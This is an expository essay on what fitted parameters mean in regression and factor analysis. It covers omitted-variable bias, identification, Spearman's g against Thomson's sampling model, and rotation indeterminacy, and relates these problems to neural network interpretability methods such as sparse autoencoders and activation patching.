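# What econometrics, factor analysis and ecology learned about interpreting fitted parameters, and what carries over to neural network interpretability

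## What a fitted parameter is and how its meaning can fail

A fitted parameter is a number that a statistical procedure chooses so that a model matches a set of data. Examples include the slope of a line through a set of points, the weight that ties a vocabulary test to a supposed verbal ability, and each of the billions of weights in a large neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. Computers fit parameters routinely, but working out what the numbers stand for is harder, and psychologists, economists and ecologists have argued about it for a century. They have asked whether a factor behind a table of test scores corresponds to a mental capacity, whether a coefficient in a demand equation describes what buyers do, and whether two species that keep turning up in the same places depend on each other. Researchers who study the insides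 of neural networks now face similar disputes.

### A coefficient and the variables around it

Linear regression describes an outcome y as a weighted sum of other variables plus a remainder:

y = β₁x + β₂z + e

Here x and z are the explanatory variables, or regressors, β₁ and β₂ are their coefficients, and e is the error, the part of y that the weighted sum doesn't account for. Measuring each variable from its own average removes the need for a constant. Least squares, the usual fitting procedure, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. With a single regressor x, the coefficient is E(xy)/E(x²), the average of x times y divided by the average of x squared (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*).

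People usually read β₁ as the difference in y that goes with a one-unit difference in x while z stays the same. The condition that z stays the same makes the meaning of β₁ depend on which other variables the analyst put into the equation.

Suppose that y follows the rule y = x − 2z + e, and that z tends to rise by 0.8 for each unit of x, so that z = 0.8x + v, where neither v nor e has any connection with x. An analyst who has no record of z regresses y on x alone. Substituting the rule for z into the rule for y gives the result:

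y = x − 2(0.8x + v) + e = (1 − 1.6)x + (e − 2v) = −0.6x + (e − 2v)

Leaving z out of the regression changes the coefficient of x from 1 to −0.6. That is the correct coefficient for the best linear prediction of y from x alone, and a larger sample would only estimate it more precisely. In general, the regression without z gives x a coefficient of β₁ + β₂δ, where β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients of x and z in the full regression and δ is the slope of z on x. Statisticians call β₂δ omitted-variable bias, but it is a bias only if the analyst wanted to estimate β₁.

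In US school data, the coefficient of spending changes sign when a second variable is added. Guber (1999), in *Getting What You Pay For*, regressed each state's average score on the SAT, a college admission exam, on its spending per pupil. Each extra $1,000 was associated with a score 20.9 points lower, which seems to support newspaper columnists' claim that money does not buy better schools. Guber then added the percentage of eligible students who take the exam. The coefficient of spending became +12.3, and each additional percentage point of test-takers was associated with a score 2.85 points lower. Only 4% of students took the SAT in Utah, against 81% in Connecticut, and where few students take it, those who do are mostly strong students aiming for selective colleges in other states. By the formula above, the share of test-takers must have risen by about 11.6 percentage points with each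 extra $1,000, since 12.3 − 2.85 × 11.64 = −20.9.

Both spending coefficients were statistically significant at the 1% level, so a significance test would not have revealed the problem. Guber does not treat +12.3 as final. The errors of the second regression show a U-shaped pattern, which suggests that a straight line does not fit the relationship with test-taking, and state averages cannot show when or how money helps. Including another missing variable could change the coefficient again.

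### The factor model

In a regression the analyst at least has a column of data for every regressor. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed mainly for intelligence tests, keeps the weighted sum but puts variables that nobody has observed on the right-hand side. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, writes the model as

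x = Λξ + ε

The symbol x now stands for a list of observed variables, such as one person's scores on p tests, each rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. ξ (xi) stands for the person's values on m latent factors, which are unobserved variables assumed to explain why the scores correlate, with m smaller than p. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings with a row for each test and a column for each factor, and its entry λⱼₖ is the weight that links test j to factor k. ε (epsilon) is the unique part of each score, which the factors don't explain and which includes measurement error.

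If the factors are independent of the unique parts, the model implies a definite table of correlations among the tests:

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Σ (sigma) is that table, Φ (phi) contains the correlations among the factors, and Ψ (psi) contains the variances of the unique parts, usually with zeros off the diagonal. The raised T means that rows and columns are swapped. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48, and their unique parts should have variances of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Fitting starts with the observed correlations and finds loadings, factor correlations and unique variances that reproduce them closely.

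The unobserved terms let the model do more than a table of correlations can, but they also make it harder to check. Delatte (2025), in *The Role of Unobservables in Statistics and Econometrics*, argues that this trade-off is general. A model made only of observable variables can describe how the data are distributed, and an analyst can in principle test every assumption in it. Adding unobservables lets a model explain the data, but some of the assumptions linking the unobservables to the data can't be tested, and Delatte calls accepting them a "leap of faith".

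### Identification and observational equivalence

Before asking whether a sample is large enough to estimate a parameter, one has to ask whether any sample could be. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave an early formal treatment and applied it to economics and factor analysis side by side. They use "structure" for one complete account of how the data arise: a particular probability distribution for the unobserved variables, together with particular equations that turn those into observed ones. Each structure S generates exactly one distribution of the observed variables y, which they write H(y | S). A model is a set of structures, namely all those that the analyst's assumptions leave open. Two structures S and S* are observationally equivalent if

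H(y | S) = H(y | S*) for all y

and the model identifies a parameter in a structure S₀ if the parameter has the same value in every structure of the model that is observationally equivalent to S₀.

Two accounts are observationally equivalent when they imply the same probabilities for everything one could observe. A parameter is identified when all observationally equivalent accounts agree on its value. Lewbel presents this as a thought experiment that asks whether we would know the parameter if we knew the entire population from which the data come. If we would not, collecting more data of the same kind won't determine its value.

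Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001) give a harmless example in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*. Suppose y = α + βx + u, where the error u has an average of μ that may not be zero. The data determine β and the sum α + μ, but not α and μ separately, so α = 3 with μ = 0 fits exactly as well as α = 1 with μ = 2. Analysts set μ to zero by convention, and this is uncontroversial.

Koopmans and Reiersol consider two quantities that lie on a straight line with slope β, where the observer sees each quantity only with a normally distributed (bell-curve) error. If the true quantities are also normally distributed, two averages, two variances and a covariance fully describe the distribution of the observations. Any slope can reproduce those five numbers, provided that the true quantities vary little enough. If the observations do not follow a joint normal distribution, the slope is unique. Whether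 β has a determinate value therefore depends on the shape of a distribution, which someone looking for a slope is unlikely to check first.

Identification therefore always depends on assumptions, and an analyst willing to assume enough can identify anything. Koopmans and Reiersol warned that a model's specification should rest on prior knowledge and perhaps on simplicity, "but not on the desire for identifiability". This rule is hard to follow in factor analysis, because rotating the factor axes changes the loadings but not the implied correlations, so the loadings have no unique values until the analyst adds restrictions.

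### Three questions about any parameter

People who ask what a parameter means want to know more than whether it is unique. Hendry and colleagues point out that economists also call a parameter "identified" when it corresponds to what the analyst was looking for, or when it bears the interpretation a theory gives it. If uniqueness were enough, they remark, one could "identify" an approaching Mini as a Rolls-Royce by making false claims about its size and shape. They reserve the word "structure" for features of an economy that stay the same over time and under policy interventions. Their distinctions suggest asking of any fitted parameter whether it is unique, whether it refers to anything, and whether it can be used to predict the effects of an intervention.

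A parameter can pass one of these and fail another. The coefficient of −0.6 is unique, since any large sample of x and y will yield it. Whether it predicts the effect of changing x depends on the causal relation between x and z. If raising x also raises z, then raising x by one unit lowers y by 0.6 in total. If z drives x, or a third variable drives both, then intervening to raise x by one unit leaves z unchanged, and y rises by 1. With normally distributed variables, all of these causal structures can imply the same joint distribution of x, y and z, so an analyst with perfect records of all three variables still could not determine which number to use.

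For latent factors, the more troublesome question is whether they refer to anything real. *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* (2009), a set of lecture notes on data mining, describes a "natural impulse" to "reify the factors", that is, to suppose that a real variable lies behind each factor and that changing it would change the scores. Sometimes that is right, but good fit is weak evidence for it. The notes cite a result of the statistician David Bartholomew, that for any linear factor model with k normally distributed factors there is a population of k + 1 distinct clusters with the same averages and covariances. A one-factor model can therefore fit a set of test scores very well when the population consists of two types of people and no underlying ability varies by degree. With three or more tests, the single factor's loadings would even be unique, apart from their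 sign. The data would show two humps if the clusters were far apart, but might not if they overlapped.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a general form of this difficulty. Let p(o) be the distribution of everything observed, z a hidden attribute, and q(z | o) any conditional distribution of z given the observations. The product p(o)q(z | o) is a complete model, and its distribution over the observations is p(o) whatever q is. Unless something outside the data restricts q, infinitely many incompatible accounts of the hidden attribute therefore predict the observations equally well.

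That may not matter for forecasting in a stable world. Koopmans and Reiersol allow that "prediction without change in structure" needs only the regularities in the observed data. It matters when part of the system changes. Hendry and colleagues describe British models of the demand for money that used the market rate of interest as the cost of holding cash and current-account balances. After an Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, the rate on those accounts rose from zero to near the market rate, about 12%, within 18 months. People moved large sums into the accounts, and the models' forecasts failed badly. Models that used the difference between the two rates continued to forecast well, with the same coefficients as before. While current accounts paid nothing, the market rate and the difference between the rates were equal, so both kinds of model would have fitted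 any amount of data from those years equally well.

### Activations, directions and patching

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in three steps: divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Single neurons are the obvious parts, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units. Lately they often use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then name each unit, for example "refusal" or "French text", usually after looking at the inputs that activate it, and check whether the name correctly describes what the unit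 does.

An activation is a number that part of a network produces while processing an input. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with the input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the input as a⁽⁰⁾ and the activations of layer l as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), meaning that each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. A layer of 1,000 neurons gives a list of 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions across the neurons, and a point's position along it is a weighted sum of activations, like the right-hand side of a regression. Patching means replacing some activations partway through a run, often with values from a run on another input, then letting the rest of the network compute as usual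 and seeing how the output changes.

Patching lets interpretability researchers directly test the effect of a change, which a psychologist with a table of test scores cannot do. This matters because the omitted-variable problem exists inside networks too. Joshi and colleagues take the case of a language model that refuses some requests. Activations at one layer might predict the refusals because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both. Replacing those activations and measuring the refusal rate tests whether the layer has an effect under the conditions tried, but does not show that the layer is the only mechanism of refusal. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the data may also fail to determine which dictionary of directions produced the activations, even when a feature's value can be read from them accurately, and recovering the right direction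 would still not establish how the network uses it.

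## Spearman's general factor of intelligence and Thomson's dice

The first latent factor was the general factor of intelligence, and psychologists still disagree about what it stands for. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did better than average in one subject tended to do better in the others. He explained the pattern with a single unobserved variable, which psychologists now call g. On this theory, a mark in English is the sum of g, a specific factor that matters only for English, and random error. The specific factors are independent of one another, so marks in different subjects correlate only because of g. Some subjects can depend on g more than others. In Spearman's data, classics depended on it more than telling musical pitches apart did.

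### Spearman's tetrad test

Since tests in a one-factor model correlate at the product of their loadings, four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would have these correlations:

| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.42 |

The rows are proportional. Test 1 correlates with tests 3 and 4 at 0.63 and 0.54, and both numbers are 1.125 times the corresponding correlations of test 2. Multiplying the correlations in pairs gives a check that doesn't require knowing the loadings:

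r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃ = 0.3024

Each product contains all four loadings once, so the three products must be equal. The difference between two of the products is called a tetrad difference, and Spearman treated near-zero tetrad differences throughout a table as evidence for a single general factor. A table of positive correlations can easily fail this test. If r₁₂ were 0.50 instead of 0.72, all six correlations would still be positive, but r₁₂r₃₄ would drop to 0.21.

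Spearman's own data came close to passing. The statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in a critical essay, *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), that larger and more varied collections of tests did not, because some tests still correlated after researchers had allowed for g. Psychologists responded by adding narrower factors, such as verbal or spatial ability, and kept g as the largest factor or the top of a hierarchy. The psychologist John Carroll, who worked on such hierarchies, estimates in a 1995 commentary on *The Mismeasure of Man* that a factor like g typically accounts for about half of the variance that a test shares with other tests.

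A large leading factor is weaker evidence than a table of vanishing tetrads. If every correlation in a table is positive, a theorem of matrix algebra guarantees a leading factor on which every test has a positive loading, whatever produced the correlations. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this factor is large, so Shalizi checked its size by simulation, filling tables for five imaginary tests with random correlations between 0 and 1. Over 1,000 such tables, a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. Shalizi estimates that g typically describes about a third on real intelligence tests. But the first random table, the only one for which Shalizi reports the result, overwhelmingly failed a statistical test for a single factor. Tables that pass such a test seem to need a better explanation than chance.

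### The same correlations from random bonds

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed that even vanishing tetrads don't require a general factor. If two totals are each the sum of twelve dice, and six of those dice are shared, the totals will correlate at about 0.5 over many throws, because half of the variation in each comes from the shared dice. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), Thomson made up test scores from overlapping sets of dice and obtained the proportional pattern that Spearman had found in school marks. He claimed only that Spearman's cases were "by no means 'crucial'", because they were equally compatible with the presence or absence of a general ability.

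In later versions Thomson replaced the dice with "bonds", a deliberately vague word for the small causes behind a performance, such as inherited traits, habits or pieces of knowledge. Tredoux (2025), in a commentary that sides with Spearman, sets out the arithmetic. Suppose that there are N bonds, which vary independently from person to person, each with a variance of 1. Test i draws on each bond with probability pᵢ, and a person's score is the sum of the bonds that the test draws on. The test then uses about pᵢN bonds, so its variance is about pᵢN. Two tests i and j have about pᵢpⱼN bonds in common, and this number is their covariance, since independent bonds contribute to it only when both tests use them. The expected correlation is therefore

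rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

The number of bonds cancels out of the correlations. Shares of 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36 have square roots of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so they give exactly the table above. With 1,000 bonds, test 1 would use 810 and test 2 would use 640. They would share about 518, for a correlation of 518/√(810 × 640) = 0.72. In any single draw the overlap will be off by a few bonds, so the tetrad differences will be close to zero but not exactly zero. Only about 91 of the 1,000 bonds would enter all four tests, and no bond would account for more than 1/360 of the variance of any score.

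The one-factor model and Thomson's model with many bonds are observationally equivalent given only a table of correlations. A loading of 0.9 can mean that a test depends heavily on one common cause, or that it draws on 81% of a large stock of small, unrelated causes.

### A simulation with 2,766 abilities

Shalizi simulated a variant of Thomson's model with 11 tests, as in the revised Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, and a pool of 500 abilities that tests could share. For each test, the computer picked a random number between 1 and 500 and drew that many abilities from the pool. It then picked another number in the same way and gave the test that many abilities that no other test used. There were 2,766 abilities in total, all independent of one another. Each test used at least 232 of them, and only three abilities were used in all 11 tests. Shalizi generated these abilities for 1,000 simulated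 people, summed them into test scores and added a little measurement error.

A single factor described 47.8% of the variance in the scores, with loadings between 0.416 and 0.955. A standard significance test gave no evidence that more than one factor was needed (p = 0.709). Each test's loading depended on how many shared abilities it happened to use. By the same reasoning as before, a test that uses t abilities in total, s of them shared, should have a loading of about s/√(500t). The first test used 478 shared abilities and 28 of its own, so its predicted loading was 0.95, and its fitted loading was 0.955. When Shalizi repeated the simulation 1,000 times with new random draws, the single factor described only 29% of the variance on average, which is still close to the figure for real tests.

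Shalizi doesn't propose the simulation as a theory of the mind, and points out that it reproduces Spearman's pattern too well. The simulated scores easily pass a test for a single factor that real test batteries, such as Wechsler's, all fail. The simulation does show that such correlations can arise from thousands of independent causes, none of which dominates. Thomson eventually went further and called g "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon". Neither the dice nor the simulation can support that conclusion, and Shalizi grants that a single general ability might exist.

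### Gould's charge of reification

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould brought the dispute to a wide audience in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his followers of reifying g by treating a mathematical axis through a table of correlations as "a 'thing' with a locus in the brain". He argued that g is consistent with opposite causal explanations, since people may do well on most tests because they were born smarter or because they had good schools, enough food and books at home. He also argued that g disappears when the analyst places the factor axes differently, as the American psychologist Louis Thurstone had done.

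Carroll replied that Gould had misunderstood what factor analysts claim. In Carroll's view, a factor is at most a source of variance or a dimension, a useful abstraction like mass or force, and that it causes anything is only a hypothesis for later research to test. He also held that factor analysis has no bearing on heredity and environment, and that both can contribute to the same factor. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of g, had replied similarly in a 1982 review of Gould's book. He argued that what Gould called reification was the ordinary scientific practice of proposing unseen entities to explain observations, as physicists did with gravitation and biologists with genes.

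That is a good defense of proposing g, but a proposal still needs evidence. Jensen was later much less cautious than Carroll. In a summary of his 1998 book *The g Factor*, which Ingber (2000) reprints in *Statistical mechanics of neocortical interactions*, he describes g as "a property of the brain" and as the cause of the positive correlations. So Jensen, at least, held the position that Gould attacked. Jensen's hypothesis may be true, but the correlations cannot be the evidence for it, because Thomson's bonds would produce them too.

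Realists hold that a latent variable exists whether or not anyone measures it, while constructivists regard it as something researchers make up to organize their data. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that the usual factor model makes sense only on the realist view, because it treats the factor as a common cause of the scores, and a summary computed from the scores can't have caused them. They also warn that the model describes differences between people, so even a perfect fit across a population doesn't show that the same factor operates inside any one person.

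By Tredoux's account, Thomson wrote in 1950 that his objections would vanish if psychologists admitted that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. He allowed that g might still be "useful and influential in the lives of men". He dropped the concession from the next edition of his book, a year later.

### Whether the bonds are general ability in pieces

Tredoux argues that Thomson's model restates Spearman's. For independent bonds to make test scores correlate, each bond must be able to raise the score on any test that draws on it, whether the test covers vocabulary or geometric puzzles. But a cause that can help with any mental task is a small piece of general ability. Thomson also simply assumes that each test uses a certain share of the bonds, and this share plays the same role as a g loading. Tredoux calls the bonds "a gaggle of little gs" and sees no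 reason why positing a thousand unobserved causes should be less of a reification than positing one. Thomson had heard this objection by 1949 and was irritated by it. He insisted that he meant not only that g is composite but also that the causes underneath it were "an inextricable tangle".

The arithmetic partly supports Tredoux. Let G be the sum of all N bonds. The correlation between test i and G is pᵢN/√(pᵢN × N) = √pᵢ, which is the test's loading, and the expected correlation between any two tests is zero once G is held constant. G therefore meets every statistical requirement that Spearman set for g. The blogger Dalliard makes the same point in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply to Shalizi, by comparing g to height, which is a real difference between people even though it is a sum of the lengths of many bones.

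Dalliard also argues from prediction, citing a large British study that measured g at age 11 and compared it with school examination results about five years later. g accounted for about 59% of the differences between pupils in mathematics and about 18% in art and design. These figures show that the score is useful, but they don't identify what produces it, because a sum of bonds could predict grades just as well as a single property of the brain could.

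The two models can predict different effects when something changes the causes of the scores. In the one-factor example, an increase in g would raise test 1 by 1.5 times as much as test 4, measured in standard deviations, because their loadings are 0.9 and 0.6. In Thomson's version, the effect of increasing G depends on which bonds increase. Raising all of them equally gives the same ratio of 1.5, but raising only the 360 bonds that test 4 uses would raise test 1 by only 0.54 times as much as test 4. G is a good predictor in both cases, but raising general ability has an effect of definite size only if general ability is a single thing.

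### Abilities that help each other grow

Psychologists have since proposed other ways to get a general factor without a common cause. Van der Maas and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed the idea of mutualism from ecology, where two species can each help the other to thrive. In their model, a child's abilities start out unrelated but support each other as they develop. A larger vocabulary, for instance, might make it easier to learn to reason, and better reasoning might make it easier to work out the meanings of new words. When growth levels off, ability i reaches

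xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. Suppose there are ten abilities, their K values vary independently across people with equal variance, and every M is 0.08. Solving the ten equations shows that each ability is proportional to Kᵢ + 0.286 × (K₁ + … + K₁₀). Each ability therefore depends partly on the K values of all the others, and any two abilities correlate at 0.58. All the tetrads vanish, and a one-factor model fits perfectly, with a loading of 0.76 for each ability, even though no variable in the system acts on all ten abilities at once.

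Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's theory. It also explains correlations by overlap but drops the assumption that all the shared elements are alike. Most tests draw on a limited set of executive processes, such as holding information in mind and controlling attention, and also on processes that deal with words, shapes or numbers. A weakness in the executive processes limits performance on many tests, however good the other processes are. This addresses one of Jensen's objections to Thomson, which Dalliard quotes. Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles that require almost no knowledge, correlate highly with vocabulary tests, although the two seem to have few elements in common. If both depend on the same executive processes, they can correlate without having much else in common.

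Dalliard regards mutualism, like sampling, as explaining how g arises rather than refuting it. That is fair if g means a dimension along which people differ. But mutualism is incompatible with Jensen's claim that g causes the correlations, because in a mutualistic system the abilities become correlated by affecting each other.

### Evidence that could separate the models

The correlations may come from the way people build tests. Shalizi suspects that psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones. Dalliard answers with tests whose designers were not trying to find g. The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery treated the general factor as a statistical artifact, yet all 29 of its subtests correlate positively, at between 0.046 and 0.728. In the Minnesota study of twins raised apart, participants took 42 tests from three separately designed batteries,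 and all 861 correlations were positive. This is good evidence that the pattern is more than an artifact of test selection, but it doesn't help choose among the models above, which were all built to explain positive correlations.

Dalliard also reports that the three Minnesota batteries gave statistically indistinguishable g factors, and takes this as evidence against sampling. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Thomson's model also predicts one g for all three. The formula √(pᵢpⱼ) holds for any two tests that draw at random on the same stock of bonds, whichever battery they belong to.

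Heritability is also weak evidence that the general factor is a real cause. If each of the abilities in Shalizi's example were partly inherited, the test scores would be too, and so would any factor that an analyst computed from them. Shalizi notes that the sum of a person's height and blood fat level is also heritable, though it measures nothing of interest.

The data may contain information that correlations can't show. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of research notes, Shalizi suggests looking at the geometry of the scores. If a few factors determined people's expected scores on many tests, those expected scores would all lie on a line, a plane or some other low-dimensional surface, whereas thousands of bonds would scatter them in every direction. Measurement error blurs the difference. Spearman's own theory also gave each test a specific factor in addition to error,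 and these factors would scatter the expected scores too, so the method could work only against versions of the factor model without specific factors.

Evidence from brain damage is more informative. If two tests correlate because they use many of the same bonds, an injury that ruins one ability should also harm the other. Jensen pointed to people who have lost one ability almost completely while others that normally correlate with it remain intact. He compared such abilities to two electric motors on one battery, which both slow down as the battery runs low, although a fault in one doesn't stop the other. These cases count against the simplest form of sampling, but they don't establish a common cause. They also fit mutualism, in which abilities are separate parts that can help each other grow in childhood and fail independently later. Shalizi uses similar cases against g, arguing that factor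 analysis had predicted none of the specific patterns of impairment that neuropsychologists found.

Training studies come closest to an experiment for which the models predict different results. Dalliard cites one review in which people who retook tests gained least on those with the highest g loadings, and another in which practice at working-memory tasks improved the trained skills but not other abilities. If practice strengthened shared bonds, the gains should have spread to other tests in proportion to their correlations with the practiced ones. Under mutualism, we would also expect some spread, at least in children and over longer periods. The results fit a general factor that practice doesn't affect, but they would also fit the bonds model or mutualism if practice mainly teaches people tricks for one kind of test.

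A direct test of Jensen's view would require identifying the brain property he had in mind and measuring it without mental tests. If he was right, the correlations between tests should largely disappear among people who have the same amount of that property. No known candidate comes close to meeting this condition. Brain size, for example, has a correlation of about 0.4 with intelligence in adults, according to Tredoux. That corresponds to about 16% of the variance, so holding brain size constant would leave most of the correlation between tests in place.

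## Thurstone's mental abilities and the choice of axes

In any factor model with two or more factors, an analyst can turn the axes to any angle without changing how well the model fits the data. Gould's claim that g disappears when the axes are moved depends on this property. Each position of the axes gives different loadings and usually suggests different names for the factors. Louis Thurstone, who extended Spearman's method from one factor to many, accepted this in 1933 and spent much of the next twenty years looking for a rule that would pick out the right position.

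### Why turning the axes doesn't change the fit

Suppose that the factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the model implies correlations of ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which is a square table of numbers with QQᵀ = I, where I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by Q turns or flips the axes but keeps them at right angles. Replacing the loadings Λ with ΛQ gives

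(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

The implied correlations and the fit stay the same. A person's factor values change from ξ to Qᵀξ, but since ΛQQᵀξ = Λξ, the factors' combined contribution to each test score does not change. The new factors are also still uncorrelated, with variances of 1. The correlations therefore give no reason to prefer Λ to ΛQ, however large the sample. Statisticians call this rotation indeterminacy.

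Take two verbal tests that load only on a first factor and two numerical tests that load only on a second. A 45-degree turn changes the loadings as follows:

| Test | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Addition | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Number series | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

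Before the turn, an analyst would name the factors "verbal ability" and "numerical ability". After it, the first factor looks like general ability, since every test loads on it positively, and the second separates people who are better with numbers from people who are better with words. The correlations stay the same. Vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 before the turn and at 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 after it. Vocabulary and addition are uncorrelated before the turn and remain so after it, at 0.32 − 0.32 = 0.

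If the factors were causes, the two versions would predict different effects. Raising the verbal factor would improve only two of the tests, while raising the general factor would improve all four. *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* makes the same point by rotating the factors 30 degrees, after which a variable that depended on one factor depends on two. The notes add that, despite rotation, the fit can still show how many factors there are, but not which ones.

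### Thurstone's 1933 address

In *The Vectors of Mind*, an address to the American Psychological Association, Thurstone (1934) compared factors to forces in physics. A physicist can describe a particle's acceleration with one arrow in the direction of motion or with three arrows along the x, y and z axes, and the choice is "entirely a matter of convenience". Thurstone thought it was just as indeterminate whether there "really" are several factors when one would be enough.

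The data do set a minimum number of factors, however. Thurstone replaced the ones on the diagonal of the correlation table with each test's communality, the share of its variance that the common factors explain. The smallest number of independent factors that can reproduce the table is then its rank, the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. A table has rank 1 when its tetrads all vanish, so Spearman's test is the special case of one factor. With real data, sampling error makes the rule approximate.

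In one of Thurstone's studies, 1,300 people each thought of someone they knew well and underlined the adjectives that described that person. Five factors accounted for the correlations among 60 adjectives. Thurstone illustrated the geometry with three factors, where each adjective is a point on the surface of a ball and strongly correlated adjectives are close together. The points stay in place wherever the analyst draws the axes. He therefore trusted clusters of adjectives, such as friendly, congenial, broad-minded, generous and cheerful, more than the factors.

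Thurstone applied the same reasoning to g. William Brown had used 20 tests to support Spearman's theory. Thurstone needed two factors to account for them, and found that the tests formed a verbal cluster and a perceptual cluster. Brown identified the perceptual cluster with g and attributed the rest to verbal ability. Thurstone thought it would be "just as logical" to call the verbal cluster general and attribute the rest to a perceptual factor.

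But Thurstone thought some positions of the axes were better than others. All mental tests correlate positively, so their vectors point in roughly similar directions and form a cone. He wanted to place the axes around the edge of the cone, where every loading would be positive or zero, because he found negative abilities hard to interpret. He hoped these axes would correspond to independent genetic elements, and he expected an axis through the middle of the cone, where g would be, to be "fictitious". The address offered no genetic data for this link, which Thurstone called "my conviction" and held before he had a rule for placing the axes.

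### Simple structure

Thurstone arrived at the rule of simple structure, which is to choose a rotation with as many zero loadings as possible. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, quote the five criteria from his 1947 textbook. Every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and every factor should have zero loadings on at least as many tests as there are factors. For each pair of factors, several tests should load on one but not the other, and only a few should load on both. If there are four or more factors, a large share of the tests should load on neither factor in each pair.

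In the four-test example, the verbal and numerical axes satisfy the criteria that apply to two factors. Rotating the axes by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees removes all the zero loadings, so the zeros determine the axes up to their order and signs.

Thurstone regarded simple structure as more than a convenience because most imaginable data would not have it. When he plotted the tests' loadings on two factors, a good simple structure appeared as two streaks of points running out from the origin, and he could turn the axes to lie along them. If the points were spread evenly inside a circle, no position of the axes would produce many zero loadings, and such a plot "leaves one unconvinced". Chance alone would rarely produce the streaks, so finding them is informative. Thurstone believed his criteria were probably enough to make the solution unique, but he had no proof. He also tried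 the method on measurements of boxes, whose true dimensions he knew.

Streaks can also come from the choice of tests. In the 1933 address, Thurstone advised researchers to include several similar tests of each kind. Five vocabulary tests and five arithmetic tests will form two clusters in almost any sample because the tests within each group are similar, so the clusters don't show that the mind has two corresponding parts. Tucker (1954), in *The Objective Definition of Simple Structure in Linear Factor Analysis*, concluded that whether simple structure can be objective depends on the design of the study as well as on the criterion.

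The criteria also exclude Spearman's general factor, g, because it has nonzero loadings on every test and the criteria require each factor to have several zeros. An analyst who follows Thurstone's rules will not find g among the factors even if it exists, so its absence is not evidence against it.

### Varimax, quartimax and correlated factors

Thurstone turned the axes by hand and judged the plots by eye. He wanted a calculation to replace this, and Thurstone (1954), in *An analytical method for simple structure*, mentions many attempts before one that "seems at last to be successful". The calculation that became standard was varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958. For p tests, it looks for the rotation that maximizes

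V = Σₖ [ (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ² )² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on factor k. It is large when a few loadings are big and the others are near zero. In the four-test example, V is 0.145 with the verbal and numerical axes and 0.010 after the 45-degree turn, so varimax selects the verbal and numerical axes. *Principal Component Analysis versus Factor Analysis* (2021) describes Kaiser's procedure. The computer first rescales each test's row of loadings to a length of 1. Then it turns two axes at a time and skips any pair for which no turn would increase V.

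Quartimax, a slightly older method, maximizes only the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings. It leaves out the second term of V, which counts against a factor with large loadings on every test. To see the effect, give the four tests positive correlations, as real mental tests have: 0.53 between tests of the same kind and 0.45 between a verbal and a numerical test. Suppose that the common factors explain 53% of the variance of each test. The table shows three solutions, with each test's loadings on the first and second factor:

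| | Quartimax | Varimax | Correlated factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tests | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.64, 0.35 | 0.73, 0 |
| Numerical tests | 0.70, −0.20 | 0.35, 0.64 | 0, 0.73 |
| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

All three imply the same six correlations. Quartimax gives a strong general factor and a weak contrast, and varimax gives two group factors that overlap.

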